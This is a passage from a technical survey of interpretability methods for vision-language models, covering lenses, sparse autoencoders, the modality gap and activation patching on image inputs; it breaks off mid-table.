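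GPT-5 judged the labels. Its prompt contained the photograph, with a red box around the token's patch and the eight patches next to it, and the five best words from one lens. GPT-5 marked words as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (an idea or activity connected with it) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fit any of these categories. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

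Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine purpose-built models, the logit lens stayed below 25% at the lower layers but reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of the OLMo models, about as high as LatentLens. LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% across all layers.

The released models varied more. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D, 78% on Molmo-72B and 55–62% on Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The last two results contradict the claim in Krojer and colleagues' abstract that most visual tokens are interpretable in all the models they studied.

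The tuned lens, which Joseph had recommended as a check on early layers, did not help. It applies a correction at each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final-layer predictions. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens from four of their models. The table gives the percentage of visual tokens that GPT-5 accepted, averaged over layers.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
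|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

A likely reason is that the tuned lens approximates the model's final prediction, and training does not tie the prediction at a visual position to the content of the patch. For example, in an image with printed text, LatentLens returned "couch" for a patch with the word "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", which is plausible as the next word but describes the patch poorly.

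DINOv2 learned from images alone, yet its visual tokens were about as interpretable as those of CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captions. Interpretable tokens therefore seem to require caption training for the adapter but not for the image encoder. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the adapter between CLIP and OLMo to answer only whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. Replacing the three-layer adapter with a single matrix lowered the share by only 0.2 points. Tokens also became interpretable in the earliest layers first. After 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps, 67% of tokens in the first two layers were interpretable, against 17% in the deeper layers.

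At the input, visual tokens most resembled text representations from the middle of the language model. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of their nearest neighbours came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest text came from layer 16, whatever the visual token's own layer. All six released models showed a similar jump to later layers. Krojer and colleagues' explanation is that a text token starts as an isolated word and needs several layers to absorb its context, while a visual token has already been through an encoder that mixed in the rest of the image. In the purpose-built models, the cosine similarity between a text token and its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

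This helps explain why the older lenses did badly in early layers, since they compare visual tokens with single vocabulary items. It also qualifies the 2025 finding that a language model's middle-to-late layers align best with the vision encoder, because visual tokens can carry the content from the earliest layers in a form that text takes on only in later ones.

### Whether the model uses what the labels describe

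A model may ignore the content that makes a visual token resemble a caption. Krojer and colleagues admit that they do not know whether LatentLens's labels reflect anything that influences the output, a point one of their reviewers pressed. They tried zeroing either 30% of the interpretable tokens or 30% of the others to see which harmed captions more, but some models behaved strangely, and they left the results out as too preliminary. Their caption scores are another reason for caution, because models with DINOv2 averaged 4.4 on a ten-point scale and the rest averaged 6.8, although the two groups' visual tokens were about equally interpretable.

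Neo and colleagues had already found labels in the model that did not seem to affect its output. In a photograph of apples, the logit lens returned numbers at background positions, as if the model stored a count there. Overwriting those tokens with an average vector did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens. But when the researchers overwrote an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of 576, LLaVA stopped mentioning the object in 72% of cases, compared with 2% when they overwrote 40 random tokens. The object's description clearly depends on those positions, but the test replaces each vector completely, so it does not show whether the description depends on the specific direction that the lens reads as the object's name.

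Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, tested directions. They began with a kind of image content that does have a correct word, printed text. They placed single words on photographs and looked for attention heads whose output at the answer position favoured the printed word. In all four VLMs they studied, replacing the output of the top 10% of heads with an average destroyed the ability to read. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model answered "feathers". They then added up the matrices that determine what each head $i$ in layer $l$ passes on,

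$$L = \sum_{(l,i)} W_O^{(l,i)} W_V^{(l,i)}$$

and applied the logit lens to $Lh$ in place of $h$. This "verbalization lens" gave sensible labels from the first layer on.

An approximate inverse of $L$ turns the output row of a word into a direction $v$ in the residual stream, which makes it possible to edit what the lens reads. At every visual position and layer, Feucht and colleagues removed the component of $h$ along the direction for the object's name and added a larger amount of another object's direction:

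$$h' = h - \lambda v_{\text{old}} + \alpha \lambda v_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h \cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}$$

Where the old object is absent, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the edit does almost nothing. After an edit with $\alpha = 4$, Qwen3-VL-2B described a photographed ant as an iPod on a green plant stem. Over 256 ImageNet photographs, such edits were more effective than edits along the unembedding rows. Directions that the lens can read therefore influence the description in the two Qwen3-VL models that were edited. The edits worked best with $\alpha$ above 1, perhaps because some information about the old object remains outside the removed direction. The experiment does not test LatentLens's own reference vectors.

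### Loose matches and content without a name

Lenient judging could inflate the percentages. A token is accepted if one of its five words relates to anything in the box, which covers nine patches, or even to something elsewhere in the picture. In one of Krojer and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 accepted 11.7% of tokens after 100 training steps, when the adapter had learned very little. In another, GPT-5 accepted 38% of tokens from the model retrained to answer "top" or "bottom", because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

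LatentLens also has an advantage over the other two lenses because its labels come from descriptions of photographs, so even a random one may fit. The logit lens, by contrast, draws on a whole vocabulary that includes word pieces and fragments of code. The low score after 100 steps, with the same captions, suggests that this advantage is small. Feucht and colleagues provide a better check with a lens that uses the ordinary vocabulary. With the same kind of judge, it scored about the same as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 percentage points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The readable content in early layers is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of the captions.

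Individual labels are less reliable than the overall share. Retraining an adapter from a different random seed left the share almost unchanged, but on average only 2.5 of a token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same. In another test, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o write new phrases for the labels of 20 tokens and kept those with the highest cosines. A different word then ranked first for seven of the tokens. LatentLens also returns labels when the nearest neighbour is a poor match. At layer 16 of several models, the best cosines cluster around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4, well below the 1.00 of the invented example.

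A patch's label can name something that is in the image but not in that patch. Feucht and colleagues measured how well the positions their lens labelled with an object's name overlapped with the object's true outline. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap was 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.161 for the plain logit lens. They suspect that the model stores some general information about the image at arbitrary positions.

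Better matching would not help with content that has no name. The exact curve of a wing or the grain of a table may affect the answer to some question, but the closest caption will only contain "wing" or "table". Consistent with this, 45–50% of LatentLens's labels are nouns and 3–6% are colour words, while less than 1% are shape and texture words. Krojer and colleagues caution that Visual Genome favours objects, so the shortage of shape and texture words may come from the corpus. The full phrase can supply some of the missing detail. In a hand check of 50 interpretable tokens, the words before the match improved the description in 64% of cases and misled in 8%.

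The edited photographs show more directly that a one-word label leaves out content the model uses. The iPod that replaced the ant was glossy and reddish-brown, like the ant. When Feucht and colleagues replaced a tractor with a revolver, Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to resemble a classic car, which accounted for the wheels, licence plate and driver still in the picture. Wheels and colours have names, so a longer list of labels could have included them. Researchers could look for content that has no name by swapping two visual tokens with the same labels and checking whether any of the model's answers change. If they do, the tokens differ in a way that affects the model but that the lens cannot express.

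Unreadable tokens are weaker evidence than readable ones. Krojer and colleagues noticed that the tokens the embedding lens failed to label often came from unremarkable background regions, which may contain little to describe. Sparse autoencoders can find features without a list of names, but researchers still have to interpret them.

### LatentLens on the four-degree scale

LatentLens fits the second degree because it keeps the logit lens's procedure and changes little beyond the reference vectors. The switch from inner product to cosine is minor, since the embedding lens already used cosines. Krojer and colleagues note that Eyal and colleagues had already built a similar index from text in 2022, a large collection of contextual word vectors linked to their sentences. The verbalization lens also fits the second degree, because it combines the logit lens with a way of summing attention heads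 that researchers had developed on language-only models.

These results weaken the premise that modest repairs cannot make a text-built tool's output meaningful for visual tokens. The failure of one such repair, the tuned lens, did not show that visual tokens need their own method, because new reference vectors raised the average share of interpretable tokens from 24% to 68%. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens did poorly, another second-degree change did much better. Lin and colleagues' claim that visual embeddings require new dedicated methods therefore looks too strong for content that words can describe. The claim remains open for other content, because all of these lenses return words.

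## Whether images and text share internal features

Several groups have already trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on text and labelled their features. Researchers can apply one of these feature dictionaries unchanged to visual tokens and check whether it describes them as well as it describes words. If it does, the text-built tool carries over at the first degree of the scale; otherwise, images may need their own dictionary.

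### Signs of a poor fit

Let $\hat{x}$ be an SAE's reconstruction of an activation $x$, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ its strength. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

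Suppose a model's text activations all lie in a plane, and the dictionary has learned the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. A visual token at $(3,0,4)$ lies outside that plane. The dictionary's closest reconstruction is $(3,0,0)$, which leaves a squared error of 16, compared with the token's squared length of 25. High error therefore indicates that a token contains something the text features cannot represent.

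Real dictionaries have many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so they can often assemble an unfamiliar vector from many unrelated features. The error may then be acceptable even though too many features are active to interpret. A good fit requires low error with about as few active features as on text. Researchers also need to compare the features' names with the picture, because a few wrong features can still add up to roughly the right vector.

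### Early evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the idea that text features might also cover images. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Although the training data was text, the team noticed that features also responded to relevant images. Their four examples were features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure.

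The detailed tests of these features used text. A later edition, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), reports that Claude 3 Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations per feature, all from the SAE's training data, and judged the strong ones highly consistent with the features' descriptions. The bridge feature was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The researchers had picked the four features for being easy to interpret, so the examples show that some text features respond to images, but not how many do or how much of an image they capture.

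Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, saw a similar overlap in LLaVA-1.5 when the model processed the same concept as an image and as text. They relied on inspection and describe the finding as preliminary.

### A frozen language model as a measuring instrument

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff and colleagues measured how well a language model's text features fit image representations at every layer. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, and trained only a linear adapter between them. Because the language model never changed, they could use Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, as a fixed record of its text features. Training an ordinary VLM also changes the language model, so a poor fit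 might only mean that the SAEs are out of date.

For layer $l$ and $N$ visual tokens $v_l^i$, they computed the average error and the share of the dictionary in use:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_l^i - \text{SAE}_l(v_l^i) \rVert^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\text{SAE}}} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_l^i \rVert_0$$

where $z_l^i$ is the list of feature strengths for token $i$, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts its nonzero entries and $d_{\text{SAE}}$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The comparison came from 5,000 examples, each with a text-only version in which a written statement of the relevant facts replaced the photograph.

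They checked the feature descriptions on another 1,000 examples. They discarded features that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text data. They then took the three strongest remaining features across all visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

Error and the number of active features settled around layer 18 of 26, where matching descriptions also became much more common. These three results are the evidence for the paper's claim that the encoder's outputs align poorly with the language model's early layers.

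The error curve is the weakest of the three results because $E_l$ depends on the length of the vectors. A visual token ten times as long as a text token would have a hundred times the error at the same relative accuracy. The match rate avoids this problem, but an image passes if one of three descriptions fits any part of it. The frozen model was also less capable than a fully trained one. It scored 39.6% on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.0%.

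### Whether the delay is general

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on three frozen language models. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, visual tokens again began with high error and many active features, and resembled text only near the end of the network. In LLaMA-3.1-8B they never resembled text. Error and the number of active features stayed high at every depth, and the match rate stayed low.

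The late alignment is therefore not a general property of VLMs. Kravets and colleagues suggest that LLaMA's representation space is harder for an adapter to target. But each language model needs its own SAEs, and LLaMA's may work less well than Gemma's on unfamiliar vectors. The test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

A different method casts doubt on the delay in the Gemma family as well. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, whose language model had learned to handle images. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer, started from a grey picture, and adjusted the picture over 600 steps until its representation at that layer pointed in the same direction as the word's. They then asked GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation, what the picture showed. If GPT-5 answers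 "Jupiter", the word's direction must contain visual information about Jupiter.

At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities, more than 70% of the seasons and over 30% of the celebrations. It was given a hint about the category ("What animal is in the image?"), and without the hint it could reliably recognise only animals. Wybitul and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound because an unrecognised picture may only mean that the optimisation failed. However, they searched for pictures that match a word, and ordinary photographs of the same thing may match it less well.

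The two results are compatible. Before comparing vectors, Wybitul and colleagues subtracted the mean over 100 assorted words from each word vector, and the mean over the patches of a plain grey picture from each patch vector. A text SAE applied to raw visual tokens has no such correction. If all visual tokens are shifted by the same amount relative to text, the shift adds to the SAE's error at every position, even when the difference between the vectors for a planet and a dog has the same direction in both modalities.

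LatentLens suggests another possible cause of the early misfit. It found that early visual tokens resemble text from later layers, so a text SAE for layer 2 may be the wrong dictionary for visual tokens at layer 2. Researchers could easily test both explanations by subtracting the average visual token before applying the SAE and by trying each layer's dictionary on the tokens of every other layer. If the misfit disappeared, text SAEs would need only a different baseline or layer to work on early visual tokens.

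### Training the model to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues took another route. Their framework, VISTA, keeps the text SAEs and changes the adapter. During training it adds the SAE's reconstruction error on visual tokens, averaged over a chosen set of layers $M$, to the usual loss on the words of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_l(v_l) - v_l \rVert^2$$

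The adapter now has to produce visual tokens that lead to the right answer and that the text dictionary can rebuild. Reconstruction error and the number of active features then matched those of text from the first layer onward in all the language models, including LLaMA. The average match rate across layers roughly tripled for Gemma 2 2B with the DINOv2 encoder. The smaller Gemma model became slightly worse on standard benchmarks, while LLaMA improved on most of them.

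The drop in error is not evidence that text features suit images, because the training aimed to reduce that error. The match rate and the effect of editing features are better evidence, since neither was a training target. To test editing, Kravets and colleagues took 100 photographs from COCO and, only at the patches inside an object's box, either subtracted the text direction for that object or added the direction for a different one. A language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but introduced invented details, and 2 if it worked cleanly. The table gives the average scores with Gemma 2 2B.

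| Vision encoder | Removal, ordinary adapter | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary adapter | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Text directions hardly worked in DINOv2 before the retraining and worked well after it, but in CLIP the retraining made the edits slightly less successful. Kravets and colleagues attribute the CLIP result to poor localization. The visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP. Editing the patches that show a cat does little if the model represents "cat" elsewhere, so a good fit to the dictionary is not enough to make a feature usable for local edits.

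VISTA addresses a different question from Venhoff and colleagues. Applying a text SAE to an existing VLM tests whether the SAE describes that model. VISTA builds a new VLM that the SAE can describe, so its feature labels explain only the new model. That may suit a developer who is about to train a VLM, but someone who has to examine a released model cannot retrain it and report the result as a finding about the original. If anything, the low scores with the ordinary adapter show that the unchanged SAE did not fit the unchanged model.

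*Sparse CLIP* (2026) makes a similar trade-off for dual encoders. It makes CLIP's features sparse during training instead of fitting an SAE afterwards, and the resulting features work for both images and text. Both projects change the model instead of the interpretability method, so they fall outside the four-degree scale.

VISTA is also limited by gaps in its dictionary. A rare visual concept with no text feature of its own may activate a broader, less precise one. A larger text SAE would help only if the language model represents the concept.

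### The modality gap and split concepts

Even in CLIP's shared space, image vectors and caption vectors occupy separate regions, a separation researchers call the modality gap. An SAE trained on both often learns one feature for a concept in images and another for the same concept in text. A search for everything that activates the text feature for "baseball" will then find captions but miss the photographs.

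Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, propose that the split occurs because the concept has a different direction in each modality. They describe an image vector $x$ and the vector $y$ of its caption as

$$x = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i \psi_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $\phi_i$ its direction in images and $\psi_i$ its direction in text. If all the directions agreed, $x$ and $y$ would be identical and there would be no gap. Under these assumptions a gap implies that at least one concept has two directions. The assumption that the photograph and the caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths is generous, though. Most captions leave out much of the picture, and some of the gap may come from what they omit.

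To measure the directions, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors from four dual encoders: CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They treated an image feature and a text feature as the same concept when both tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs, then computed the cosine distance between their directions, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. Features whose activity was more strongly correlated had closer directions, but in all four models the distances stayed well above zero even for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8. In CLIP, a pair of features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees.

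Some of that distance may come from how the features were matched, since things that often appear together, such as a bat and a ball, can have correlated features without being one concept. Training also adds variation, which could be measured by comparing two SAEs trained on the same images from different random starts. Still, the baseball directions are far closer to each other than two random directions would be, since random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A single direction does not fully capture what images and text share here.

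The algebra explains why an ordinary SAE keeps two features. If the dictionary has room for both directions, using both gives the lowest error, and nothing in the training objective rewards sharing. Suppose that the SAE has to represent one concept with a single feature. The best compromise lies halfway between $\phi$ and $\psi$, and the share of each vector's squared length that it loses is

$$\frac{1 - \rho}{2}, \qquad \rho = \phi \cdot \psi$$

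For the baseball pair, $\rho = 0.58$ and the loss is 21%. A method that forces images and text to share features therefore produces a worse reconstruction.

Several SAE designs can reduce the split between image and text features. The SAE in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) encourages a matching image and text to use the same features, and was trained on CLIP and on CLAP, a similar model for audio and text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found split dictionaries in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 with standard SAEs, but more shared features with an SAE based on matching pursuit, which selects features one after another. The split therefore depends on both the model and the SAE's design.

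Lee and colleagues instead let the directions differ. They train a separate SAE for each modality, then pair the features that tend to be active together. The pairing renumbers the features but leaves both dictionaries unchanged. They compared the methods on CLIP with the same total number of SAE parameters, measuring how often the right caption for a COCO image ranked first when they compared only the lists of active features. It ranked first 16.0% of the time with the paired SAEs, 7.1% with the group-sparse penalty and 6.1% with one ordinary SAE trained on everything. Reconstruction error was 0.089, 0.105 and 0.090 respectively. On ImageNet classification, the group-sparse version was slightly ahead, at 26.6% to 25.1%.

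The pairing method is a second-degree change because it trains a familiar tool on each modality's data and adds a standard matching step. Lee and colleagues tested it only on dual encoders and leave VLMs such as LLaVA to future work. VL-SAE (Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas by learning one set of concepts for both modalities with a separate decoder for each, so a concept can have one dictionary entry but two directions.

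### Neighbourhoods in place of directions

All of these methods describe a concept by a direction that means the same thing everywhere in the activation space. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, question that premise. The activations may lie on something like a curved surface, which needs many directions to describe as a whole although a few are enough within any small area. Their method, LENS, therefore divides the space into overlapping neighbourhoods. An activation in neighbourhood $k$ has the form

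$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the neighbourhood, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions that apply only there, $z$ gives the position along them and $\epsilon$ is noise. The statistical name for this model is a mixture of factor analysers. Kachko and colleagues fitted 8,192 neighbourhoods at each of three layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They sampled equal numbers of visual and text tokens from each captioned image, because visual tokens would otherwise have swamped the text. A second VLM then named a random selection of neighbourhoods from their most typical image patches and text fragments.

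The neighbourhoods show that a modality gap also exists inside generative VLMs. Kachko and colleagues called a neighbourhood mixed if neither modality supplied 80% or more of its tokens. LLaVA had no mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Qwen3-VL had 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27. This pattern may reflect DeepStack, which adds image features at several early layers. Even at the peaks, under 6% of neighbourhoods were mixed. Some of those had a clear shared subject, such as one in Qwen3-VL that contained pictures of polar bears and the words for them.

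To test whether the neighbourhoods affect the output, the researchers moved activations part of the way towards a centre while the model processed its prompt:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

They compared this with two ways of adding a global direction. One used directions from VL-SAE. The other, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for relevance to the concept and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving visual tokens towards a neighbourhood made up mostly of image patches scored 1.31, compared with 0.23 for VL-SAE and 0.09 for difference-in-means. LENS also scored highest in most of the other early- and middle-layer conditions. In a human evaluation of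 80 outputs, its median score was 1.64, compared with 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt and about 0.3 for each direction-based method.

Moving visual tokens towards a neighbourhood of mostly text tokens worked almost as well, at 1.24, although layer 8 had no mixed neighbourhoods. The decoder can evidently use a text-like vector at an image position. But at high values of $\alpha$ the edit largely replaces a visual token with an average text token, so its success does not show that the model would have used the same representation for a photograph.

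The comparison also varies the type of edit along with the use of local geometry. LENS pulls an activation towards an average of real activations, while the other methods push it along a line and may produce activations that never occur in the model normally. The advantage could come mostly from LENS's milder edit rather than from local geometry. Pulling activations towards the plain average for a concept, without using neighbourhoods, would be a useful control. Difference-in-means had a further disadvantage at visual positions because its directions came entirely from sentences, and VL-SAE was scored on its own concepts rather than those of LENS.

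A separate test without steering supports the local description. Kachko and colleagues matched photographs of 1,000 ImageNet classes with pictures of the written class names. At layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, the correct match ranked first 14.9% of the time with raw activations and 48.6% with neighbourhood coordinates. On LLaVA, accuracy on the same task stayed below 5%. The study covers two VLMs and one source of captioned images. Steering was less reliable in late layers, and the method does not identify the attention heads or MLPs that create a neighbourhood.

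The objection to global directions also applies to text-only models. Kachko and colleagues adapted LENS from a method that Shafran and colleagues (2026) had used to analyse and steer text-only language models. They changed the sampling, added image patches to the labelling, and let the user choose whether to edit visual or text positions, so LENS is also a second-degree change. Global directions may still work less well in VLMs than in text models because of the modality gap. LENS's lead was particularly large for edits that included visual tokens, which is consistent with this, but difference-in-means used directions derived from text, which could explain part of the lead. A fairer comparison would use a separate SAE for each modality, as Lee and colleagues do, and test whether neighbourhoods still have a larger lead on images than on text.

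## Causal tests and circuits across image and text

Feature dictionaries describe what a model represents at one layer, but they do not identify the attention heads and MLPs that turn a photograph into an answer. Activation patching can identify them, but it needs a second input for comparison, and a good one is harder to find for a photograph than for a sentence.

### What to compare a photograph with

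Replacing "goldfinch" with "bullfinch" in a sentence leaves the other words in place, while repainting the bird in a photograph changes many patches at once. Adding noise to the original photograph avoids the need for a second one, but the model may fail on the unfamiliar input for reasons unrelated to the bird. An activation may then score highly only because restoring it returns the model to a familiar state.

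The corrupted run also sets the scale of the score. In an invented case, the logit of "goldfinch" minus the logit of "bullfinch" is 5 on the clean photograph and −3 on the corrupted one. Overwriting one activation in the corrupted run with its clean counterpart raises the difference to 1. The share of the effect recovered is

$$\frac{1 - (-3)}{5 - (-3)} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.5$$

The activation restores half the effect, but this is enough to change the model's answer because any positive difference favours "goldfinch". A study that counts only changed answers would therefore record a full success, but would record no effect for a patch that raised the difference from −3 to −0.5, even though that patch recovers 31% of the effect.

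Measuring recovery in probability gives a third result. If these are the only two plausible answers, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities of 99%, 5% and 73% for "goldfinch", so the patch recovers 72% of the lost probability. The gap between the measures widens when the corruption is severe. If the corrupted difference were −8, a patch that raised it to −4 would recover 31% of the lost logit difference but less than 2% of the lost probability.

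### Noise on BLIP's patches

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built what they describe as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. They studied BLIP, whose design differs from LLaVA's. An image encoder produces 577 patch embeddings, a question encoder receives them through cross-attention at successive layers, and a decoder generates a one-word answer.

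They adapted the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues had used on language models. They multiplied the image's patch embeddings, rather than its pixels, by noise from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. They then restored one clean state at a time, at one layer and one token position, and measured what share of the correct answer's probability this recovered. They used questions about colours because BLIP answered 80% of those correctly, compared with 26% of questions about location and 3% of questions about counting. The counting score was low partly because BLIP tends to write numbers as digits.

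On average over 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers had much effect. The last three layers mattered most in the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process image and text separately until the end, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that still have a weak effect.

Another possible explanation is the corruption itself. A multiplier with these settings falls between −1 and 1 in only about 16% of draws and is negative in about 42%, so most values grow in magnitude and many change sign. After a state is restored at an early layer, every later layer reads these distorted embeddings again and may undo the repair. Any small improvement that remained would then not show in the probability score. Palit and colleagues chose their noise level as a compromise, since recovery is trivial with weak noise and impossible with very strong noise.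 They could not explain why recovery did not always fall as noise increased.

### Matched pairs of images

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) corrupts an image by replacing it with a second photograph instead of adding noise. The pipeline, called NOTICE, uses pairs of images that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy on grass and a goat on grass, or a happy face and an angry one. The labels come from three existing datasets, so the researchers don't have to edit any pictures. Each pair has a question such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" To corrupt the text instead, the researchers keep the image and replace both options with wrong ones from another question. They change only one modality at a time, so they don't test the effect of changing both together.

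The researchers applied NOTICE to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The MLPs in the middle layers had large effects with matched images, but with noise only the last MLP layers did, as in the earlier BLIP study. They also made counterfactual images for BLIP with Stable Diffusion, for example by turning a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The generated images sometimes had flaws such as extra fingers, but the patching results closely resembled those from real pairs.

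Two realistic kinds of corruption therefore produce consistent results, while noise produces a different one, so the emphasis on BLIP's last layers probably came largely from the noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues also cite the resemblance to results on text as support for their method, but this is weaker evidence because patching is partly meant to test whether models handle images and text in similar ways.

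The image pairs are less well matched than two sentences that differ by one word. The puppy and the goat may be in different fields, and the same visual token may cover grass in one photograph and an ear in the other. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders recognise objects against any background, so only the meaning has to match. They also avoid the position problem by patching at text tokens, which are the same in both runs. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) also relies on identical prompt tokens, whose states differ between the two runs because they attend to different images. Patching there can show where image information affects the text positions, but not how the model processed it at the visual positions.

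Patching results depend even on the choice of text position. In LLaVA, patching single attention heads at the correct answer word changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, but patching some heads at the final "Assistant:" token changed it by as much as 0.4.

Several heads mattered in every task. In BLIP, head 0 of layer 3 mattered in every task whether the researchers corrupted the image or the text, and its attention linked words to the matching objects. The LLaVA heads that mattered for both modalities mostly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that attracted a lot of attention elsewhere in the model, rather than picking out objects. These descriptions of the heads come from inspecting attention maps, while the patching shows only that the heads affect the answer.

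Researchers have since found other ways to make image pairs. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits an object, an attribute or a relation in the picture. VisualCounterfact, a dataset that Rudman describes, includes recoloured objects such as a purple banana. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors photographs for questions whose answer is "left" or "right" and keeps only pairs that the model answers correctly in both versions. Mirroring is easy and keeps the difficulty constant, but it works only for questions about horizontal position. A researcher can also keep the image and change the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs one altered image, such as a blue strawberry, with two prompts, one asking for the colour in the picture and the other for the object's usual colour.

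Even with good pairs, the usual patching procedure can fail. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports tests on nine VLMs with images such as a blue banana. The researchers inserted states from a run on a normal yellow banana into the run on the blue one. The technique that locates factual recall in text-only models failed because the visual information was spread across the sequence. Overwriting the whole sequence at one layer changed answers. Patching only the text tokens changed 0–2% of answers, while patching only the image tokens reproduced the full effect in the three largest model versions.

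This seems to conflict with the effects NOTICE found at text positions. However, one study counted changed answers and the other measured differences in logits, and a shift of 0.4 logits often leaves the top answer unchanged. The studies also used different models and layers. In any case, a researcher who patches only the last position, as is common with language models, may miss most of an image's effect.

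### The same task as text and as an image

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether VLMs use the same components for text and images. They gave three VLMs the same tasks in both formats and looked for the circuit that performs each version. The table describes the tasks and gives the models' accuracy in percent, first for text and then for images.

| Task | The two forms | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma 3 12B |
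|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects, or a picture of them | 79 / 71 | 49 / 66 | 89 / 73 |
| Arithmetic | A typed calculation, or an image of it | 99 / 68 | 26 / 23 | 99 / 88 |
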